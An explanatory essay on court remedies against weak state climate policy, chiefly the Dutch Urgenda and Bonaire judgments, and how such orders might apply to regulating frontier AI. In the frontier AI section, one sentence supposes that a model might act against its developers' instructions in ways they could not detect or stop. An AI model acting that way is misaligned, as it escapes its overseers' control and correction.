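# Court-ordered remedies against weak state climate policy, and which of them could work for frontier AI

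## What a court can order when a state's protection is too weak

A remedy is what a court orders or declares once it has found that someone broke the law. In most lawsuits it gets little attention because it follows directly from the wrong. A debtor must pay the debt, for example, and a prison must release someone it held unlawfully. Since 2015, however, courts in several countries have found that governments were doing too little about climate change, and choosing a remedy in those cases has often been difficult. The Dutch courts set a figure for emissions, Germany's Constitutional Court gave parliament a deadline, and Ireland's Supreme Court struck down the government's plan. A court would face the same choice if claimants persuaded it that a state regulates the most powerful AI systems too weakly.

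### Breach and remedy

Even when a state has broken the law, a claim can fail because the court cannot order the remedy requested. In *Juliana v. United States*, a group of young Americans asked for a government plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that they had evidence of real injuries, but it dismissed the case because it thought it did not have the power to order and supervise such a plan. *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur consultation on the role of justice systems* (Reyes, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to obtain a direct order to cut emissions. Roach (2021) argues in *Judicial Remedies for Climate Change* that North American climate cases have largely failed, partly because litigators were too ambitious.

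Choosing a remedy is hardest when the breach is a failure to regulate. If officials do something unlawful, a court can usually order them to stop or undo it, but there is no single way to correct an omission. Stoyanova (2018), in *The Disjunctive Structure of Positive Rights under the European Convention*, calls rights to protection "disjunctive" because any of a wide range of measures might satisfy them. Suppose a state lets a chemical plant run without safety rules and people die. The state could have banned the process, licensed the plant, inspected it every month or made the owner redesign it. A court may be certain that doing none of these was unlawful and still have no legal ground for preferring inspections to a redesign. If it picks one anyway, it raises a problem under the separation of powers, the division of tasks among legislature, government and courts.

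Lozada Gomez and Çalı (2025), in *From Litigation to Implementation*, a study for the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights at Oxford, point out that a climate remedy has to deal with both present harm and harm to people not yet born, and that the science keeps changing after the judgment. The power to act on climate change is also divided among government bodies. In Pakistan, a court-appointed commission overseeing climate policy struggled to get separate ministries for water, agriculture, energy and the environment to work together.

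### The forms of order

An injunction is a binding court order to do something or stop doing it. The Lahore High Court issued one in 2015, in the case that led to the Pakistani commission, ordering the government to carry out its existing climate policy. A declaration is a court's statement that conduct is unlawful, without an order to act. The European Court of Human Rights granted roughly this to an association of older Swiss women in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024). The court found critical gaps in Switzerland's climate rules and left the Swiss authorities to work out how to fill them.

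When a court quashes a government plan or decision, it annuls it, and the state must either remake it lawfully or drop it. In 2020 the Irish Supreme Court quashed a national climate plan because it lacked the detail a statute required. Judges do not write the new plan, but they explain in their reasons what a lawful one must contain. Courts also seem fairly receptive to a related kind of claim, that officials left climate change out of an ordinary procedure such as an environmental impact assessment. Reyes and colleagues cite a count of 105 such claims, filed since 2015, that reached a country's highest courts, of which at least 42 succeeded.

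A court can declare a statute unconstitutional but leave it in force until a date by which the legislature must amend it. This is called a declaration of incompatibility with a deadline. In the German case, *Neubauer*, the judges gave the legislature until 31 December 2022 to say in more detail how emissions targets would continue after 2030 (Fortune, 2021). South Korea's Constitutional Court made a similar ruling in 2024, with a deadline of February 2026.

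A target order is an injunction that requires the state to achieve a measurable result but lets it choose how. In the standard example, a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, the Dutch courts ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

A halting order stops an activity until the state has put adequate rules in place. Its drawback is that it also stops any good the activity was doing. None of the fifteen climate cases that Lozada Gomez and Çalı tabulate is a clear example. The closest is from India, where in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted overhead power lines across a vast area to protect an endangered bird, the Great Indian Bustard. The area also held a large share of the country's solar and wind potential. The government objected that the order was slowing the move away from fossil fuels, and the court modified it in 2024,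 three years after issuing it.

Courts can attach further terms to an order so that the state takes it seriously:

- A supervised order is one after which the court keeps the case open and checks compliance at set dates. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, kept watch in this way after ordering the government in 2021 to take "all necessary measures" by March 2022.
- A penalty payment is a sum the state must pay for each period in which it disobeys an order. Claimants asked for one in the Belgian climate case, and the appeal court postponed its decision.
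- Provisional enforceability is the rule that the losing side must obey a judgment at once even though an appeal is pending. A Dutch court applied it in 2021 when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut emissions by 45% by 2030, so the order bound Shell until an appeal court overturned it in 2024.

The main forms can go on a rough scale, according to which decisions the court takes itself and which it leaves to the state.

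| Form of order | Who sets the result | Who sets the date | What the state must explain | Who chooses the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | State | State | Nothing specific | State |
| Quashing | State | Usually the state | Whatever the old plan left out | State |
| Declaration of incompatibility with a deadline | Legislature, within limits the court sets | Court | How the new law fills the gap | Legislature |
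| Target order | Court | Court | Nothing specific | State |
| Halting order | State, when it writes the missing rules | State, since the stop lasts until then | Why the new rules are adequate | Court at first, then the state |
| Order for one particular measure | Court | Court | Nothing specific | Court |

The halting order does not fit the scale well because it is drastic while it lasts but may determine less about the eventual rules than a target order does.

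The remedy in the bottom row is almost impossible to obtain under European human rights law. Three Austrians and an environmental organisation asked a minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels from fixed dates, such as 2025 for solid fuels and 2040 for aviation fuel, or to take equally effective measures. She refused, saying that trade law gave her no such power. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint in *Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025). It held that the right to private and family life does not entitle anyone to a particular measure from a particular authority under a law of the applicant's choosing.

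Much less is known about how well the other forms work than about how they differ. Reyes and colleagues say that nobody has the data for a systematic comparison. They tentatively conclude that the most effective orders have been those that made governments write more specific climate laws. Their leading example is Germany, where parliament responded within months. This is an informed impression from a few well-known cases, and the German parliament may have been partly willing to act already, given how quickly it moved.

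### Sorting orders by their purpose

Lozada Gomez and Çalı sort remedies differently, by what the order is meant to achieve.

Implementation-forcing remedies make a state carry out laws or policies it already has. In 2022, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the government to reactivate a dormant climate fund, which was running again thirteen months later under a new president. Target-setting remedies require new laws or policies with specific goals. Nepal's Supreme Court ordered this kind of remedy in 2018, when it told the government to enact a climate law. Parliament passed acts on forests and environmental protection the next year, but the government has remained reluctant to adopt the climate law.

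Oversight remedies create a body to monitor the state's actions, such as the Pakistani commission. It reported that the authorities had completed 66% of priority actions by 2017, though Asghar Leghari, who brought the case, has doubted that the ruling changed much in practice. Colombia's Supreme Court ordered that councils with youth representatives oversee measures against deforestation in the Amazon. The government held the required consultations but did little about the deforestation. Procedural access remedies give affected people access to courts or a say in official decisions. For example, after a complaint on behalf of indigenous Sami children, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asked Finland in 2024 to assess the effects on children before granting mining permits.

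Lozada Gomez and Çalı put target orders and deadlines for the legislature in the same target-setting group. The group therefore includes both the Dutch case, in which the court set a 25% target, and the German one, in which the court gave the legislature a deadline but named no percentage. This grouping is reasonable for studying whether states comply with judgments. It is less helpful for working out what a court must know before making an order, because a judge can set a deadline without knowing the right target.

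Supervised orders mostly fall under implementation-forcing, as the two French climate cases do, although a court that keeps checking compliance does much the same work as an oversight body. Quashing doesn't clearly fit one category. Annulling a plan because a statute demands more detail forces the state to implement that statute, while annulling a permit because officials skipped an assessment is closer to procedural access. Halting orders are also hard to classify, and the Indian case appears under two categories. Penalty payments and provisional enforceability fall outside the typology because a court can add them to an order with almost any purpose.

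### What Articles 2 and 8 require

Several of the European cases rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the Council of Europe's member states. Article 2 protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life and the home. Both impose positive obligations, meaning the state must act to protect people's rights, including against private parties.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), Article 2 requires a state to have a regulatory framework and to take practical preventive measures, for instance when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. For dangerous industries, the rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and the public's right to information is particularly important. The state must reduce the risk to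 a reasonable minimum, but it does not have to guarantee safety. It is not in breach if its rules and controls were sufficient and one person's carelessness caused the death.

Article 8 has done more of the work in climate cases. The Swiss judgment established that a state's primary duty is to adopt rules capable of limiting the effects of climate change and then to apply them in practice. As the European Court of Human Rights restated the test in the Austrian case, states have little discretion over whether to act and what to aim for, and wide discretion over means. The judges look at whether the authorities have:

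- set a timeline for carbon neutrality and quantified the emissions that remain until then;
- adopted intermediate targets;
- shown that they are meeting those targets;
- kept the targets up to date;
- acted in good time and consistently.

A single shortcoming is not necessarily a breach, because the court assesses a state's climate policy as a whole. The court has since also recognised a procedural duty to assess environmental impact. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) traces this development alongside similar rulings by other international courts. The distinction between aims and means also applies to remedies, so a national court applying these articles has a stronger legal basis for setting a result or a date than for telling the government which policy to adopt.

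### Frontier AI as the thing to regulate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older systems did one job, such as recognising faces. Private companies build most of these models, so a claimant's complaint would resemble the one about the chemical plant, that the state allowed someone else to create a danger and did not regulate it properly. A model might help a person without specialist training to make a biological weapon, or break into the computers that run a hospital or a power grid. It might also act against its developers' instructions in ways they could not detect or stop. A claimant would probably ask the state to make companies test for such dangers before release, guard their models against theft and hold back any model that fails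 the tests, where laws such as the European Union's AI Act do not already ensure this. The worst of these harms have not happened, so the claimant would have to prove that there is a risk of them.

In each of the climate cases, the court's order relied on a standard or plan that already existed. The Dutch courts could order a 25% cut in emissions because it was the bottom of the 25–40% range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, had given for developed countries. The French Council of State could insist on a 40% cut by 2030 because that target was already binding in French law. An Irish court could quash the government's plan because there was a statute to measure it against. The cases therefore show what each form of order needs in order to work, and a court dealing with frontier AI would have to find similar standards and plans or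 manage without them.

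## Urgenda: an order to reach a number

Urgenda is a Dutch foundation that promotes a faster move to a sustainable society. In November 2012 it asked the prime minister to commit the Netherlands to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2020. The state secretary for the environment replied that she shared the foundation's concerns, but that many countries had to act together to solve the problem. Urgenda then sued the state, for itself and for 886 individuals, and asked for a cut of 40%, or at least 25%. It won in all three courts.

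### Three judgments, one order

On 24 June 2015, The Hague District Court (2015) ordered the state to limit annual Dutch emissions, "or cause them to be limited", to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The quoted words were needed because most emissions come from companies and households, so the state could comply only by changing what other people did. Urgenda did not appeal against the court's refusal to order more than 25%, so the higher courts could confirm or cancel the number but not raise it.

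Spijkers (2020) explains in *The Case Between Urgenda and the State of the Netherlands* that the legal basis changed as the case moved through the courts. The District Court relied on the duty of care in Dutch tort law, and used climate treaties and Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights only as guides to what that duty required. It thought Urgenda could not invoke the two articles directly, because a foundation is not a victim of climate change. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) disagreed, because the victim requirement governs access to the court in Strasbourg, while Dutch law allows an interest group to invoke the rights of the residents it represents. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed with the Court of Appeal on 20 December 2019, about a year before the deadline.

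Relying on human rights also made it easier to justify a number. Article 13 of the Convention requires national law to offer an effective remedy. The Supreme Court reasoned that judges must therefore look for objective grounds from which to derive a concrete standard, rather than find only that the state must act.

The legal scholar Mayer points out in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change* (2023) that none of the three courts explained how to measure compliance. The government decided to count emissions for the whole of 2020, using the inventory it submits to the UN each year and leaving out land use and forestry. On that basis, the order limited emissions to 165.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda target* (2022), the limit also applies after 2020, though Mayer finds the legal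 basis for this unclear.

### From 2 °C to 25%

The judges reached 25% by following a chain of reasoning rather than calculating it themselves. The reasoning starts with a limit on warming of 2 °C above pre-industrial levels. The IPCC found in its 2007 report that warming of about 1.5 to 2.5 °C would pose significant risks to many unique and threatened ecosystems. Research like this shows how danger grows with temperature, but somebody still has to decide how much is too much. Governments did so together at the Cancún climate conference in 2010, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to aim for 1.5 °C. The Dutch state accepted the need for a limit, so the courts never had to choose one.

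Getting from a temperature to a concentration of greenhouse gases is a matter of physics. Roughly,

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ 280)

where C is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), 280 is approximately its pre-industrial level, and S is how much the planet eventually warms if the concentration doubles. The IPCC's best estimate of S was 3 °C, and with that value 450 ppm gives about 2.05 °C. But the IPCC's likely range for S ran from 2 to 4.5 °C, which gives anything from 1.4 to 3.1 °C. Staying at 450 ppm was therefore no guarantee. The Court of Appeal, citing the 2007 report, put the chance of staying below 2 °C at more than 50%.

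The IPCC then translated 450 ppm into emissions for groups of countries. Developed countries' emissions would have to be 25–40% below 1990 levels in 2020, and 80–95% below them in 2050. With a looser ceiling of 550 ppm, the range for 2020 was 10–30%. These figures depend on ideas about fairness as well as physics, because researchers had to assume a way to divide the remaining emissions between rich and poor countries. Under one method, contraction and convergence, every country's emissions per person gradually move towards the same level. The IPCC pooled the results of several such methods and warned that the ranges did not imply the cuts were politically feasible.

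Governments then referred to the IPCC's figures in Bali in 2007. In Cancún, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, urged developed countries to raise their pledges with the 25–40% range in view, and governments repeated the call at five more conferences up to 2015. The Supreme Court accepted that none of this was legally binding. However, the Strasbourg court interprets the Convention partly by looking for "common ground" among states, and Dutch judges have to follow its method. The Supreme Court held that the agreement on 25–40% was broad enough to count as common ground.

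The state's earlier position also weakened its case. From 2007 its policy had been to cut emissions by 30% by 2020. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that developed countries' offers fell short of the 25–40% needed for a credible path to 2 °C. After 2011 the government lowered its goal to the EU-wide target of 20%, without giving a scientific reason. By the time of the appeal it had also promised a 49% cut by 2030, which it had calculated by drawing a straight line to its goal of 95% by 2050. The Court of Appeal asked what cut the same line implied for 2020, and the state answered 28%.

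The District Court's choice of 25% from within the range was a legal decision. It held that the state would break the law by doing less, but that the government could decide whether to do more. The number was therefore the minimum the court thought the evidence allowed, not an estimate of the best Dutch policy.

### Objections to the number

The state argued that the range was out of date, since the IPCC's next report, in 2013–2014, gave no figures for 2020 and described other routes to 2 °C. The Court of Appeal answered that the IPCC was by then focusing on the years after 2020. Also, 87% of the newer scenarios assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, and nobody had the technology to do so on the necessary scale.

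A more serious objection was that the IPCC had given its range for developed countries as a group, and nothing in its table showed that each country had to reach 25%. The Supreme Court replied that under the UN climate convention each country is responsible for its own share, and that the state had not pointed to any agreement under which others would do more so that the Netherlands could do less. The Court of Appeal had also noted that Dutch income per head was far above the average for developed countries, which made a smaller Dutch share hard to defend. These are good reasons for the Netherlands not to go below the group's minimum, but they don't establish exactly what its share should be.

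The state also argued that it could cut emissions slowly until 2020 and faster afterwards, which in principle can lead to the same total. But carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of delay requires steeper and more expensive cuts later. The state did not explain which measures would achieve those cuts, saying only that there "are certainly possibilities". The Supreme Court held that a government departing from a widely accepted minimum must show that its alternative is responsible. This suggests that a better-prepared government might have kept its 20% target. The order rested on the science and the international agreement, but also on the state's failure to defend a different path. A court asked to set a number for AI risk would have to look for the same combination.

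Mayer warns that if judges use negotiating statements as evidence, governments may become more careful about what they say at climate conferences, and cooperation may suffer. The Supreme Court limited this risk somewhat by holding that non-binding statements matter only when they express a very widely supported view and that judges may set a minimum only in clear-cut cases, but a government lawyer would probably still advise caution.

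### Why the court could order a result but not a statute

Under the Dutch Civil Code, a court can order anyone, including the government, to do what the law obliges them to do, unless the law or the nature of the obligation provides otherwise. In 2003 the Supreme Court applied that exception in *Waterpakt*, a case about nitrate pollution, and held that courts may not order the state to enact legislation. The state argued that Urgenda was asking for such an order, since many of the measures that could cut emissions by 25% would need new laws.

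In its Urgenda judgment, the Supreme Court went back to the two reasons for the *Waterpakt* rule. One is that judges should stay out of the political decision about whether a law with a particular content is desirable. The other is that a civil judgment binds only the parties to the case, but a statute applies to everyone, so an order to pass one would indirectly bind people who never had a chance to be heard.

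Neither reason keeps courts out of legislation altogether. The Dutch constitution requires judges to set aside a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty provision. Judges may also declare that the state acts unlawfully by failing to enact a law with a certain content, because a declaration lets the legislature decide what to do next. The Supreme Court concluded that the rule forbids only orders to create legislation with specific content. It had already limited the rule this way in 2010, in a case about a political party that excluded women from standing for election.

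The 25% order was permitted because the state could choose between taxes, subsidies, closures and anything else that would work. This was true even if many of these measures would need a statute, because parliament would still decide what the statute said. The Court of Appeal had added that the state never showed why it could comply only through legislation.

No judge had asked for the ban on burning coal for electricity or the tax on imported waste, two of the main measures the state later took. Both required acts of parliament, which can make the distinction look thin, but parliament could have rejected them and passed something else. The harder case is an order that requires a law but specifies little of its content. A Dutch court issued such an order in 2026, when it told the state to put climate targets into legislation to protect people on the island of Bonaire.

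On the wider complaint that emissions policy is for politicians, the Supreme Court agreed that government and parliament have a great deal of freedom, but said that courts decide only whether those bodies have stayed within the law, which includes the Convention. It also called the case exceptional, because the state accepted that the danger was grave and that measures were urgent. The judges would have had a much harder case if the government had disputed the danger.

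### What the state did

Both lower-court judgments were provisionally enforceable, and the state promised to start complying at once. But according to Mayer, it took no measures to comply until 2019.

Meanwhile the official forecasts improved without much help from policy. The state had told the District Court that it expected a cut of 14–17% by 2020. By the appeal judgment in 2018, the forecast was 23%, with a margin of 19–27%. Most of the difference came from a new way of calculating emissions, which raised the estimate for 1990 and so made the same emissions in 2020 count as a larger reduction. The Court of Appeal nevertheless found that the situation was more serious.

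The forecasts then got worse again. In January 2019 the Dutch environmental assessment agency expected a cut of no more than 21%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Despite damning report 'we will reach climate targets', minister says* (2019). Emissions in 2019 came to 182.5 megatonnes. That left more than 16 megatonnes to cut in a single year, according to *Emissions of greenhouse gases slightly lower again in 2019*, from the national institute for public health and the environment (RIVM).

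Mayer identifies three main measures that the government put into effect in time to influence the result for 2020:

- It closed the Hemweg coal-fired power plant in December 2019, five years earlier than planned.
- It added €1.2 billion to a subsidy scheme for renewable energy.
- It extended a tax on waste disposal to waste from abroad, most of which came from Britain.

Other measures came too late, such as a cap on coal plant emissions that began in 2022 and a requirement to blend biofuel into fuel for inland ships. The government also lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways, but did so because of a separate judgment about nitrogen pollution.

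In April 2020 ministers presented a further package of measures. By then the environmental assessment agency thought the mild winter and the pandemic would probably be enough to meet the target, according to NL Times' *Gov't ready to slash CO2 emissions; Activists criticize nitrogen plan* (2020). The cabinet wanted measures anyway, because it did not expect the pandemic's effect to last beyond 2021. By November, however, the agency thought the target was within reach only if the pandemic hit the economy hard, the autumn was fairly warm and Dutch power stations produced relatively little, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Urgenda 2020 Urgenda reduction target uncertain* (2020).

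### What happened to emissions

It took more than a year after the deadline to find out whether the state had complied. In March 2021, Statistics Netherlands first estimated a cut of 24.5%, which would have missed the 25% target. The September estimate was 25.4%, and the final figure, in February 2022, was 25.5%. Using the official margin of error, Mayer calculates a 69% probability that the true figure was at least 25%.

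*Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (Statistics Netherlands, 2022) divides the 16-megatonne fall in greenhouse gas emissions during 2020 by sector. Electricity accounts for nearly 9 megatonnes, because power companies burned less coal. Transport accounts for 4.5 megatonnes, largely because the government had asked people to stay at home. Warm weather saved about 1.5 megatonnes by reducing the gas used to heat homes and offices.

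These amounts are large compared with the roughly 1.1 megatonnes by which the state beat the target. The total cut would have been about 23.4% if transport emissions had stayed at their 2019 level, or about 24.8% without the saving from warm weather. NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say* reports that officials described the role of the pandemic measures as "limited", while activists called the result a coincidence. Both descriptions are defensible, because the pandemic accounts for only about 2 of the 25.5 percentage points, but the state would have missed the target without those 2 points.

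Emissions rose again in 2021, as the economy recovered, the winter was cold and gas became more expensive. DutchNews.nl's *Greenhouse target missed in 2021 as emissions rise 2.1%* (2022) reported a first estimate of 23.9% below 1990, which statisticians later revised to 24.9%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then pushed gas prices much higher. Households and businesses cut their gas use sharply in 2022, another mild year, and emissions fell to 32% below 1990, according to NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023).

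The table below adds up the sector figures in Statistics Netherlands' *Increase in greenhouse gas emissions in 2025* (2026), leaving out land use as the government does for the Urgenda target. Its percentages differ slightly from the ones first reported because statisticians revise the whole series every year, including the figure for 1990.

| Year | Emissions (megatonnes) | Below 1990 |
|---|---|---|
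| 1990 | 222.8 | – |
| 2015 | 194.7 | 12.6% |
| 2019 | 181.6 | 18.5% |
| 2020 | 165.1 | 25.9% |
| 2021 | 167.7 | 24.7% |
| 2022 | 153.0 | 31.3% |
| 2023 | 142.8 | 35.9% |
| 2024 | 140.7 | 36.8% |
| 2025 | 142.3 | 36.1% |

Dutch emissions have therefore been well below the court's ceiling since 2022. RIVM's *National Inventory Report* (2025) describes the target as "amply met". But emissions rose by 0.8% in 2025, mainly because Dutch power stations burned more coal and gas to meet demand from Germany and Belgium. The Dutch Climate Act now aims for a 55% cut by 2030. To meet that target, emissions would have to fall by an average of 8.7 megatonnes a year, compared with 2.4 megatonnes a year between 1990 and 2024.

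### How much of this came from the judgment

Meeting a target after a judgment does not show that the judgment caused the reduction. Mayer tried to isolate the judgment's effect by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the case.

The Hemweg plant, for example, emitted an estimated 2.4 megatonnes in 2019, but cheap gas and a higher price for emission permits were making coal unprofitable, so its emissions would have fallen even if it had stayed open. Emissions from Amercentrale, a similar plant that did stay open, fell by 49% in 2020. Mayer assumes that Hemweg's would have fallen by the same share, so he credits its closure with saving 1.2 megatonnes that year. The subsidies and the waste tax had hardly begun to reduce emissions. Altogether, he attributes a cut of about 1.3 megatonnes to the measures, equal to 0.6% of Dutch emissions in 1990.

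He also accounts for emissions outside the Netherlands. When a Dutch coal plant closes, the country imports more electricity, some of it from less efficient coal plants in Germany. Mayer assumes that this cancelled 70% of the emissions reduction in 2020, and that the share falls to 55% by 2030. The EU's emissions trading system, which limits total emissions from power plants and heavy industry, offsets more of the reduction. A company elsewhere can use a permit that a Dutch plant doesn't need, an effect that critics compare to pushing down on a waterbed. Mayer assumes that it cancels a third of the remaining reduction, although he notes that researchers disagree widely about its size.

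The waste tax did the most damage. Dutch plants had been burning British waste and recovering the energy. After the tax, some of that waste went to landfill in Britain, where rotting material gives off methane. Mayer's estimates, in megatonnes, are:

| Measure | Dutch emissions, 2020 | Dutch emissions, 2020–2029 | Global emissions, 2020–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early closure of Hemweg | −1.23 | −3.53 | −0.76 |
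| Extra renewable subsidies | −0.01 | −1.62 | −1.20 |
| Tax on foreign waste | −0.03 | −0.81 | +2.72 |
| Biofuel for inland ships | – | −0.68 | −0.46 |
| Total | −1.27 | −6.65 | +0.31 |

On these figures the judgment slightly increased global emissions. That result depends heavily on the waste tax, because the other three measures together reduce global emissions by about 2.4 megatonnes. If Britain had burned more of the returned waste than Mayer assumes, the judgment could easily have reduced global emissions. His finding that the effect was small is much more secure. Even so, 1.27 megatonnes is slightly more than the margin by which the state met the target in 2020. Taken at face value, his estimate implies that the state would have narrowly missed 25% without the measures, though the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

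The state had already warned the Court of Appeal about the waterbed effect and about companies moving production abroad. The judges replied that other EU countries had their own duty to cut emissions, so nobody could assume they would do less, and that the state had not substantiated the risk of companies moving. This reasoning is legally sound, since otherwise every country could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it doesn't rebut Mayer's estimates of what happens to emissions when one country acts in a hurry.

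Mayer thinks short deadlines are a general weakness of court-ordered targets. Litigation takes time, so the deadline is close when the order arrives. The District Court gave the state about five and a half years, whereas treaty targets usually allow 10 to 15. A government that has to show a lower national total quickly will favour fast measures, and the fastest often just move emissions to another country. The national total also depends on gas prices and other things a government cannot control, so a state may comply by luck or fail despite serious effort.

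The Dutch government created much of the hurry itself. It could have used the years from 2015 to 2018 to choose measures that took longer to work but cut emissions more reliably. No court asked for a tax on foreign waste, either. Mayer accepts that an earlier start might have allowed better measures, but he sees no reason to assume that another government would have done better, and he adds that a government eager to act would not have needed the order. This is fair, but it concerns reluctant governments more than numerical targets. The *Waterpakt* rule does make the problem worse, because a court that must let the state choose the means cannot easily stop it from choosing bad ones.

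The judgment may also have had effects beyond emissions. Comparing EU surveys from before and after 2015, Mayer finds that the share of Dutch people who saw climate change as a very serious problem rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 points in the EU as a whole. He does not find a matching rise in support for stronger policy, and he sees no obvious link between the case and the Climate Act of 2019, since many other countries passed similar laws after the Paris Agreement. He also wrote that no foreign court had copied the order, which was true until a Belgian appeal court set its own target in 2023.

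His most practical criticism concerns enforcement. Nobody could say for certain that the state would miss the target until the year was over, and by then it was too late to comply. The order included no interim checks and no penalty for failure. The taxpayers the case was supposed to protect would have paid any fine, and the state could have missed a stricter target for later years too. In June 2021, when the provisional figures still pointed to a failure, Urgenda considered going back to court to ask for penalty payments but did not.

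## The Bonaire judgment: an order to write targets into law

On 28 January 2026 the Hague District Court ordered the Dutch state to put emissions targets into national law within 18 months, but did not say how high they should be. In *Urgenda*, by contrast, the courts had set a target and let the state decide whether it needed new laws to reach it. Greenpeace Netherlands brought the 2026 case for the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island with about 26,000 inhabitants, some 90 kilometres off the coast of Venezuela. Bonaire has been part of the country of the Netherlands since 2010, and its local government resembles that of a Dutch municipality.

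### What the state had done wrong

Both sides agreed that climate change was already harming Bonaire. The Hague District Court (2026) cited forecasts by the Dutch meteorological institute that the sea around the island will rise by 31–78 cm by 2100 if global emissions are low, and by 55–127 cm if they are high. The south of the island is low-lying and many residents are poor. The economy depends on tourists. About three quarters of them come to dive around the coral reefs, which warmer and more acidic water is damaging.

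Greenpeace had made separate claims about cutting emissions (mitigation) and preparing for the effects of warming (adaptation). The Dutch court considered them together because the European Court of Human Rights had assessed Swiss policy as a whole. The Dutch court declared that the Netherlands' measures, taken together, violated the right to private and family life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

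The Dutch Climate Act requires net zero emissions by 2050, but it only requires ministers to "strive" for a 55% cut by 2030. JURIST's *Netherlands court orders government to implement climate measures for Bonaire* (2026) reports that the state had not quantified how much the country could still emit, and that both sides accepted there was less than a 5% chance of cutting emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030.

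The IPCC associates a 43% global cut with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. For the Netherlands, this means a cut of about 54% below 1990 levels, so the Dutch goal of 55% is close to the global average. The court thought that rich countries with high historical emissions owed more than others. It therefore had reason to doubt the goal itself as well as the lack of any obligation to reach it.

The government had known since at least the early 1990s that Bonaire would suffer earlier than the European Netherlands, and that the island's authorities lacked the staff, money and expertise to cope. It still acted later and less systematically on adaptation there. The state argued that its measures for Bonaire differed because conditions there were different. The court replied that those conditions were reasons to do more, and sooner, and declared that the state had discriminated against the islanders.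 It also rejected the state's defence that it shares tasks with the island's government, because a country chooses its own constitutional structure and cannot use it to excuse violating people's rights.

### The orders and what they left open

Five days later, the outgoing cabinet described the orders in a letter to parliament, part of the Dutch government's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2026) series. The deadlines below include the court's March correction.

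| Order | Deadline | What the court left open |
|---|---|---|
| Put absolute emissions targets for the whole economy into national law, with interim targets and reduction paths up to 2050 | 28 July 2027 | The percentages, the type of law and the measures to reach the targets |
| Make clear how much the Netherlands can still emit | 28 July 2027 | The method of calculation |
| Adopt and carry out an adaptation plan that also covers Bonaire | 2030 | The measures and the budget |

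An absolute target limits total emissions, while a relative one might limit emissions per euro of output. Greenpeace had asked for much more than the court ordered. *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), an analysis on Verfassungsblog, describes Greenpeace's demands for net zero by 2030 or 2040 and for a carbon budget, a fixed total that the country may emit from now on. The court ordered the state to meet its UN obligations in time and let the government and parliament choose how. It prescribed no specific figures, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026).

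That restraint matters because of the *Waterpakt* rule, which forbids Dutch courts to order legislation with specific content. The court held that the rule did not bar its orders, according to Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026). Even so, the Bonaire order goes further than the one in *Urgenda*, which the state could in theory have met without passing a law. The state can comply with the Bonaire order only by making rules, which must cover the whole economy, include interim targets and meet the standards agreed at the UN. If parliament refused to set any binding targets, the state would be in breach.

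The order is easier to defend in light of the reasons behind the rule. A national emissions target mainly binds ministers, so the order does little to bind people who were absent from the lawsuit. Households and companies would feel it only through later measures, which the government and parliament would still have to choose. In the court's view, the state had also already made the political decision that such a law is desirable when it accepted a duty to set such targets under the Paris Agreement. The Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Uitspraak Klimaatzaak Greenpeace Bonaire* (2026), an internal note from the climate ministry, explains that the court used a similar argument to make its orders enforceable at once, since the state had to do only what it had already agreed to do.

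The order also leaves open the type of law, because the Dutch term it uses, *nationale regelgeving*, covers both statutes and the rules that ministers make under them. The government has chosen to prepare a bill amending the Climate Act.

Anyone will be able to check on 28 July 2027 whether the targets are in law, without waiting for emissions statistics as in *Urgenda*. But if parliament only makes the existing 55% target binding, Greenpeace could argue that a fair Dutch share is higher, and a court might have to decide on a number after all. The state could also pass the law on time and then miss the targets, but claimants could then rely on a binding Dutch standard in the next case, which the present Climate Act does not give them.

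### Are UN climate decisions legal standards?

The government's main legal objection is to the source of these obligations. In its letter of 10 April 2026, it expressed doubts about the duties that the court had derived from decisions of the UN climate conferences, the annual meetings of the countries that have joined the UN climate convention.

This objection has some merit. In its English translation, the judgment says rich countries "must" set absolute, economy-wide targets. Article 4(4) of the Paris Agreement says they "should", a word negotiators substituted for "shall" just before adopting the text. Conference decisions can be worded even more loosely. At Glasgow in 2021, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 45% between 2010 and 2030, but no single country promised to make that cut.

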